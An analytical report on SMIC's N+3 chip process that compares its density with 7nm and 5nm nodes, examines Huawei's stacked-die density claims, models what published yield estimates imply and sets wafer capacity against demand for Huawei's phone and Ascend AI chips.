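The case for calling N+3 a "refined 7nm" process rests on its dimensions. Its gate pitch is the same as that of TSMC's first 7nm process, and its gate pitch, cell height, fins and M2 wires are all larger than those of both 5nm processes in the table. TSMC sells a process of nearly the same density under the name 6nm and treats it as an extension of its 7nm technology. N+3's density is almost exactly midway between those of N7 (91) and N5 (138).

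The best argument for calling N+3 "5nm-class" is its similarity to Samsung's 5LPE. According to WikiChip Fuse, 5LPE was an extension of Samsung's 7nm process, with the same transistors and memory cells. Its extra density came from new two-fin cells with single diffusion breaks and a 36 nm M2. SMIC took much the same route with N+3, which is about 10 percent less dense than 5LPE but has a slightly finer M1. If Samsung could call 5LPE a 5nm process, the label is not absurd for N+3. However, 5LPE is the less dense of the two commercial 5nm processes, and N+3 is less dense still. The research group Epoch AI calls N+3 a "7 nm" node in one part of an article and "5–7 nm equivalent" in another.

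### What 5nm density would take

Ahmad and Wagner have sketched how SMIC could match TSMC's N5 without EUV. Their hypothetical N+4 has a gate pitch of 54 nm and a cell height of 198 nm, for a density of 137.8 MTr/mm². Samsung's first 4nm process has almost the same dimensions, 54 nm and 200 nm according to Angstronomics.

Most of the gain would come from the shorter cell. SMIC would go back from five M0 signal wires to four, which makes it harder to arrange the connections inside a cell. It would also have to narrow the space between the two types of transistor in each cell, as Intel and TSMC did on later processes. A cell of that height needs an M2 pitch of about 35 nm, too fine for double patterning, so M2 would need quadruple patterning as well.

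Shrinking the gate pitch to 54 nm would contribute the remaining 5 or 6 percent. Intel has already reached that pitch without EUV, on the process it now calls Intel 7. But if SMIC kept three M1 wires for every two gates, the M1 pitch would shrink to 36 nm and probably need quadruple patterning too. SMIC could avoid that by using one M1 wire per gate, at a 54 nm pitch, but would lose some freedom in routing. Ahmad and Wagner consider each change plausible but expect the combination to be harder than the move from N+2 to N+3. Epoch AI thinks Huawei will probably use N+4 for the Ascend 970, an AI processor due in late 2028.

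### Huawei's 55 percent

Huawei's claim that the Kirin 9050 Pro is 55 percent denser might suggest that it has already passed this point. IT之家 reports that Huawei's research paper gives densities of about 155 MTr/mm² for the Kirin 9030 Pro and 238 for the 9050 Pro, an increase of 53.5 percent. Huawei used the same percentage in November, according to *华为详解麒麟9050系列* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

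The gain comes from stacking two dies. According to Epoch AI, Huawei counts the transistors in both layers but divides by the area of the chip seen from above. Each die measures about 121 mm², so 238 MTr/mm² implies roughly 28.7 billion transistors on 241 mm² of silicon. That is 119 million transistors per square millimetre of silicon, 23 percent fewer than Huawei's figure for the Kirin 9030 Pro. If the second die does use N+2, the older process would explain about 9 of those 23 percentage points. The stacked chip has about a third more transistors than the Kirin 9030 Pro in a smaller footprint, but it uses over 70 percent more silicon.

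Huawei's absolute density figures are also on a different scale from the formula's. Huawei gives 155 for the Kirin 9030 Pro, well above the 113 that the formula gives for N+3. It is also well above the 134 that Angstronomics calculates for Apple's whole A14 chip, which is made on the denser N5 process. Ahmad and Wagner convert Huawei's roadmap to the formula's scale, which puts the Kirin 9030 Pro at 114. The same conversion would put the 9050 Pro at about 175.

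Stacking can still make a chip faster and more efficient. Older designs such as AMD's V-Cache put extra memory above or below a processor. LogicFolding divides the logic itself between stacked dies, so a signal can travel through a short vertical connection instead of a long wire across the chip. Shorter wires cause less delay and need fewer amplifying circuits. 凤凰网 reports over 50 million bonds between the dies, of which somewhat more than 5 million carry signals, and a top CPU speed 12.7 percent higher than before.

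Huawei also says that the fast CPU cores use 41 percent less power at equal performance. TechSoda reports that their voltage fell from 1.1 to 0.9 V. Switching power rises with the square of the voltage, so this drop alone would save about a third. That makes Huawei's claim plausible, although it comes from the company's own tests.

Other companies can also stack dies, and they can use denser processes. Ahmad and Wagner calculate that AMD's MI450X, a 2026 AI processor that combines dies from two of TSMC's newest processes, has a density of 460 MTr/mm² by Huawei's way of counting. Huawei's target for 2031, counted the same way, is 295 MTr/mm².

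## How many good chips can SMIC make on N+3?

Nobody outside SMIC and its customers knows what share of N+3 chips work. SMIC doesn't publish yields, and a teardown can't reveal them, because the chip in a finished phone has already passed the factory's tests and its dimensions don't depend on how many other chips failed. The Kirin 9030 Pro shows that SMIC can make enough N+3 chips for a flagship phone at a cost Huawei accepted. Public claims about the yield range from about 30 to 70 percent and are based on forecasts, rumours and assumptions. Estimates of wafer capacity differ by more than a factor of two.

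### Why analysts expect trouble

Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date* quotes Rajesh Krishnamurthy, an analyst at TechInsights, who expected N+3 to face "significant yield challenges", mainly because SMIC prints very finely spaced metal wires with DUV multi-patterning. He based this prediction on the chip's structure, just after the first N+3 phones went on sale.

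The finest wires are in M0, whose 32.5 nm pitch requires quadruple patterning. chentfred counts up to five masks for the layer. A 5nm layer takes one or two exposures with EUV and at least four with DUV, according to an article from the Korean business newspaper Chosun Biz translated in SemiWiki's *China's largest foundry SMIC to start full-scale 5nm operation next year* (2025). Each extra exposure adds a risk of defects, and the losses compound. If every added step spoiled 1 percent of chips, 20 added steps would leave 82 percent unspoiled.

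Ahmad and Wagner found physical signs of the strain. The M0 trenches, which SMIC etches and then fills with copper, narrow towards the bottom more than those of M1 and M2 on the same chip. Some narrowing is deliberate because it helps the copper fill the trench without voids, but Ahmad and Wagner attribute its extent to the trenches' tight pitch and depth. N+3's slim fins, however, were less rounded than those of TSMC's N6, even though tall, thin fins are fragile. All these samples came from working chips, so they can suggest where SMIC has little margin for error but not how often its chips fail.

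### Claims from 30 to 70 percent

The 30 percent figure comes from the Chosun Biz article, which appeared in spring 2025, months before any N+3 product. The article predicted that SMIC's coming 5nm process would yield around 30 percent, compared with over 90 percent at TSMC. It also quotes Park Yoo-ak, an analyst at Kiwoom Securities, who put SMIC's yield at less than a third of TSMC's. A third of 90 is 30, so these are probably the same estimate. The article does not name N+3 or give the chip size for the figure.

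Park also expected SMIC's 5nm process to cost 50 percent more than TSMC's. If that premium applies to each wafer and SMIC's yield is a third of TSMC's, customers would pay four and a half times as much for each working chip. If it applies to each working chip, SMIC or the state would have to absorb most of the cost of the failed chips.

The highest claim came a few months later from Fixed Focus Digital, a tipster on the Chinese social network Weibo, who put SMIC's 5nm yield at 60 to 70 percent. Sohail reports in *SMIC’s Current 5nm Yields Rumored To Be In The 60-70 Percent Range* that another leaker, @Jukanlosreve, replied on X that a source in China considered the figure invented. Neither offered evidence. Sohail was sceptical partly because SMIC had no 5nm-class product at the time. The Kirin 9030 has since weakened that objection but does not confirm the percentage.

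A second 30 percent figure, from the bank Morgan Stanley, is easy to confuse with the first. It is a 2025 forecast for Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor made on SMIC's older 7nm technology, with a die several times larger than a phone chip's. Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* took the figure from a snippet of the bank's report that a social media user had shared.

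Even fewer estimates name N+3. An undated analysis reposted in Sino Defence Forum's *Chinese semiconductor thread II* argues that Huawei's alliance of suppliers must raise N+3's yield to at least 50 percent to mass-produce the Ascend 950, Huawei's 2026 AI processor. This implies that the yield was below 50 percent at the time of writing, but the analysis reports no measurement. In late 2025 the market-research firm TrendForce still described N+2 as the most advanced Chinese process with the highest stability and yield. The safest conclusion is probably that N+3 yields less than N+2, as is normal for a new process.

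### What a yield means for a larger chip

A yield percentage means little without the size of the chip. If defects land on a wafer at random and any one of them kills a chip, then:

yield = exp(−area × defect density)

If the 30 percent yield forecast referred to a phone chip of 140 mm² (1.4 cm²), about the size of the Kirin 9030 Pro, the defect density would be −ln(0.30) / 1.4, or 0.86 defects per square centimetre. A yield of 60 to 70 percent would imply a defect density of 0.36 to 0.25.

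Epoch AI gives an area of about 400 mm² for each of the two compute dies in an Ascend 950. The table applies the same defect densities to a die of that size. A standard 300 mm wafer holds about 143 complete dies this large. The last row instead starts from Morgan Stanley's 30 percent figure and uses Epoch AI's area of roughly 665 mm² for the compute dies in the Ascend 910C, which combines two 910B dies. The results illustrate what each claim would imply and are not estimates of N+3's real yield.

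| Starting assumption | Defects per cm² | Yield at 140 mm² | Yield at 400 mm² | Good 400 mm² dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of phone chips work | 0.86 | 30% | 3% | 5 |
| 60% of phone chips work | 0.36 | 60% | 23% | 33 |
| 70% of phone chips work | 0.25 | 70% | 36% | 52 |
| 30% of 665 mm² AI dies work | 0.18 | 78% | 48% | 69 |

Morgan Stanley's 30 percent yield figure, which Wccftech's headline calls "abysmal", implies a defect density almost five times lower than Chosun Biz's 30 percent would if it referred to phone chips. At that lower defect density, a phone chip would yield 78 percent. A 30 percent yield figure for SMIC is therefore ambiguous without the die size.

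Epoch AI uses the same model. It assumes that 70 percent of 137 mm² Kirin dies work and calculates a 12 percent yield for an 800 mm² die, which is close to the largest that a lithography machine can print. The 70 percent figure is illustrative, so it does not corroborate the tipster.

The formula probably underestimates yield for large dies. Real defects tend to cluster, so they damage fewer chips, and designers can include spare circuits or sell a chip with a faulty core switched off. The formula can also overestimate yield, because a badly aligned exposure can ruin a whole region of the wafer regardless of die size.

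The Ascend 950's compute dies are about 40 percent smaller than the 910C's, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably made them smaller to improve yield. At Epoch AI's assumed defect density, the change would raise the yield per die from 18 to 35 percent. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) also describes smaller dies, joined by advanced packaging, as a possible way to get reasonable yields for Chinese AI chips. But each smaller die has less computing power, and more dies have to be connected without error.

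Stacking, by contrast, reduces the number of good chips. The Kirin 9050 Pro needs two good dies of about 121 mm² each. If Huawei bonds them before it can test them, the chance that both work is the product of their yields. With 0.26 defects per square centimetre on both dies, 73 percent of each would work but only 53 percent of the pairs, before any losses in bonding. Testing the dies first would avoid most of that loss.

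### How many wafers?

The largest public estimate of capacity comes from SemiAnalysis. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) forecast that SMIC would be able to process 45,000 wafers a month at 7nm and below by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They called these figures conservative.

Nikkei's sources gave a much lower number in February 2026. According to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), they put the whole country's output of such chips at fewer than 20,000 wafers, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years. TrendForce's summary does not state the period, but the industry usually counts wafers per month, and only a monthly figure makes sense here.

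Nikkei's number is less than half of SemiAnalysis's, even though it covers more companies. This may be partly because Nikkei counted output and SemiAnalysis counted capacity. Output lags capacity because new machines take months to reach full use and a wafer takes months to become a finished chip. SemiAnalysis's number was also a forecast, made in September for the end of 2025, and SMIC may have expanded more slowly than SemiAnalysis expected. The two may also have defined "7nm" differently. None of these explanations has been confirmed, and even together they do not fully account for the difference.

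SMIC's own disclosures do not show whether Nikkei's or SemiAnalysis's figure is right. TrendForce's *China's Top Two Foundries Hit Capacity Crunch* (2026) reports that SMIC had a total capacity of 1.1 million 8-inch-equivalent wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026, with 93.7 percent of it in use. A 12-inch wafer, the size used for advanced chips, has 2.25 times the area of an 8-inch one, so the total equals about 490,000 12-inch wafers a month. Nikkei's 20,000 would be 4 percent of that and SemiAnalysis's 60,000 would be 12 percent. SMIC added 8,000 12-inch wafers of monthly capacity during the quarter but did not say how many were for advanced processes.

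Phone sales offer a rough check on yield and capacity. In October 2026 Huawei said it had shipped over 100 million products with Kirin chips since 2023 (Yicai Global, *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips*, 2026), or about 2.8 million a month over three years. If every one contained a 140 mm² chip, of which about 450 fit on a wafer, Huawei would have needed about 9,000 wafers a month at a 70 percent yield and 21,000 at 30 percent. The second figure is more than Nikkei's total for the whole country, so either the average yield was well above 30 percent or Nikkei's count is too low. But some products will have used smaller chips or chips from before the sanctions, and SMIC made most of the rest on N+2.

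Nearly all the capacity figures combine N+2 and N+3, and there is no public estimate of how many wafers SMIC devotes to N+3 alone.

The plans for growth are even less certain than the current numbers. The Standard's *News of SMICs bid to double 7 nm chip production*, citing the Financial Times, reported in 2025 that SMIC planned to double its 7nm capacity in 2026, while SemiAnalysis forecast a rise of a third for the same year. Some of Nikkei's sources described a national goal of adding another 500,000 wafers by 2030. That is roughly SMIC's total current capacity, including older processes, and all of it would need the kinds of equipment that export controls make hardest to buy.

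### SMIC's process in other companies' fabs

SMIC may not remain the only manufacturer of N+3 chips. Ahmad and Wagner write that it is licensing both N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong's group, China's second-largest chipmaker, at the government's direction rather than by choice. Independent reporting supports only part of this. In March 2026 four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Huali, the group's contract chipmaking business, was preparing a 7nm process in Shanghai. The Reuters article, carried by Dawn as *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive* (2026), says that Huawei had worked with Huali on the process, but Reuters could not determine how Huali had acquired the technology. heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* (2026) calls it plausible that Huali was adopting SMIC's technology.

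Two of Reuters' sources expected Huali to make a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, and the Chinese chip designer Biren was already using the line to prepare a test chip. The report does not cover N+3. A licence to SMIC's process would not give Huali SMIC's yield, because Huali's most advanced production had been at 22nm and its engineers would have to learn multi-patterning on their own machines. In the short run, the licence matters mainly for export controls, because restrictions on SMIC alone would no longer contain the process.

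According to the Financial Times, three plants dedicated to Huawei's chips could together produce more than SMIC's comparable lines did in 2025, but their ownership is unclear and Huawei denied having plans for its own plants. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei owns and operates them. A plant can exist for a long time before it makes good chips in volume, so these three are better treated as possible future supply than as current supply.

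### Ascend chips and the memory limit

Epoch AI attributes the compute dies of the Ascend 950 and its successor, the 960, to N+3. These chips would be a much harder test of the process than phone chips. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026) reports that Huawei has brought the Ascend 960DT forward by nine months, to the first quarter of 2027.

Past Ascend shipments are a poor guide to SMIC's yield because, according to Patel and colleagues, Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. They expected this stock to run out by mid-2026, after which Huawei would depend on SMIC for new dies.

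Even so, both SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI conclude that memory will limit Ascend production before logic does. An AI processor needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the compute dies and supply them with data. China had stockpiled about 13 million foreign stacks before US controls took effect, and Chinese manufacturers are only beginning to make HBM in volume. Patel and colleagues estimated that domestic HBM would support 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026, while logic capacity could have supported over 5 million. They pointed out that Beijing had asked Washington to relax controls on HBM but had not asked for lithography machines.

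Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend chips. Only 240,000 use Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 are a version of the Ascend 950 with slower memory that is easier to obtain, and the rest depend on stockpiled or smuggled HBM. Epoch AI calculates these numbers from the memory supply and does not model SMIC's wafers, so it assumes that SMIC can make enough dies. It says in a footnote that the projections based on domestic HBM become upper bounds if logic or packaging runs short first.

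The yield examples can be used to test that assumption. Epoch AI's total includes 1.07 million Ascend 950s, which need 2.14 million compute dies. If 23 to 36 percent of the dies work, SMIC would need to process about 3,500 to 5,400 wafers a month to make them, which is within either capacity estimate. If only 3 percent work, it would need about 39,000 a month, twice Nikkei's figure for the entire country. Memory is therefore the tighter limit unless N+3's yield is close to the most pessimistic reading of the 30 percent forecast.

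3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* reports that JP Morgan expected Huawei to get the equivalent of 800,000 to 850,000 dies of 700 mm² from Chinese fabs in 2026. By area, that is enough for only 700,000 to 740,000 Ascend 950s. Smaller dies yield better, though, so at 0.25 defects per square centimetre the same wafers would produce about twice as much working silicon if Huawei used 400 mm² dies.

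Even if memory limits Huawei's output, other chip designers may not get enough wafers. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, consider SMIC's limited capacity a more immediate constraint on Chinese AI chips than design ability. This is plausible on Nikkei's count, which puts national output below 20,000 wafers a month. At yields of 60 to 70 percent on phone chips, Huawei's phones and Ascend 950s would together take perhaps 12,000 to 16,000 of those wafers, leaving few for anyone else. On SemiAnalysis's count, other designers would have plenty.

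Huawei's own bottleneck could also shift from memory to SMIC's wafers. Ascend chips that use slower memory avoid the HBM shortage, but each still needs two good compute dies. Epoch AI adds that Huawei could stretch its scarce memory by pairing each gigabyte with more computing power, and that the extra logic could cause this shift.
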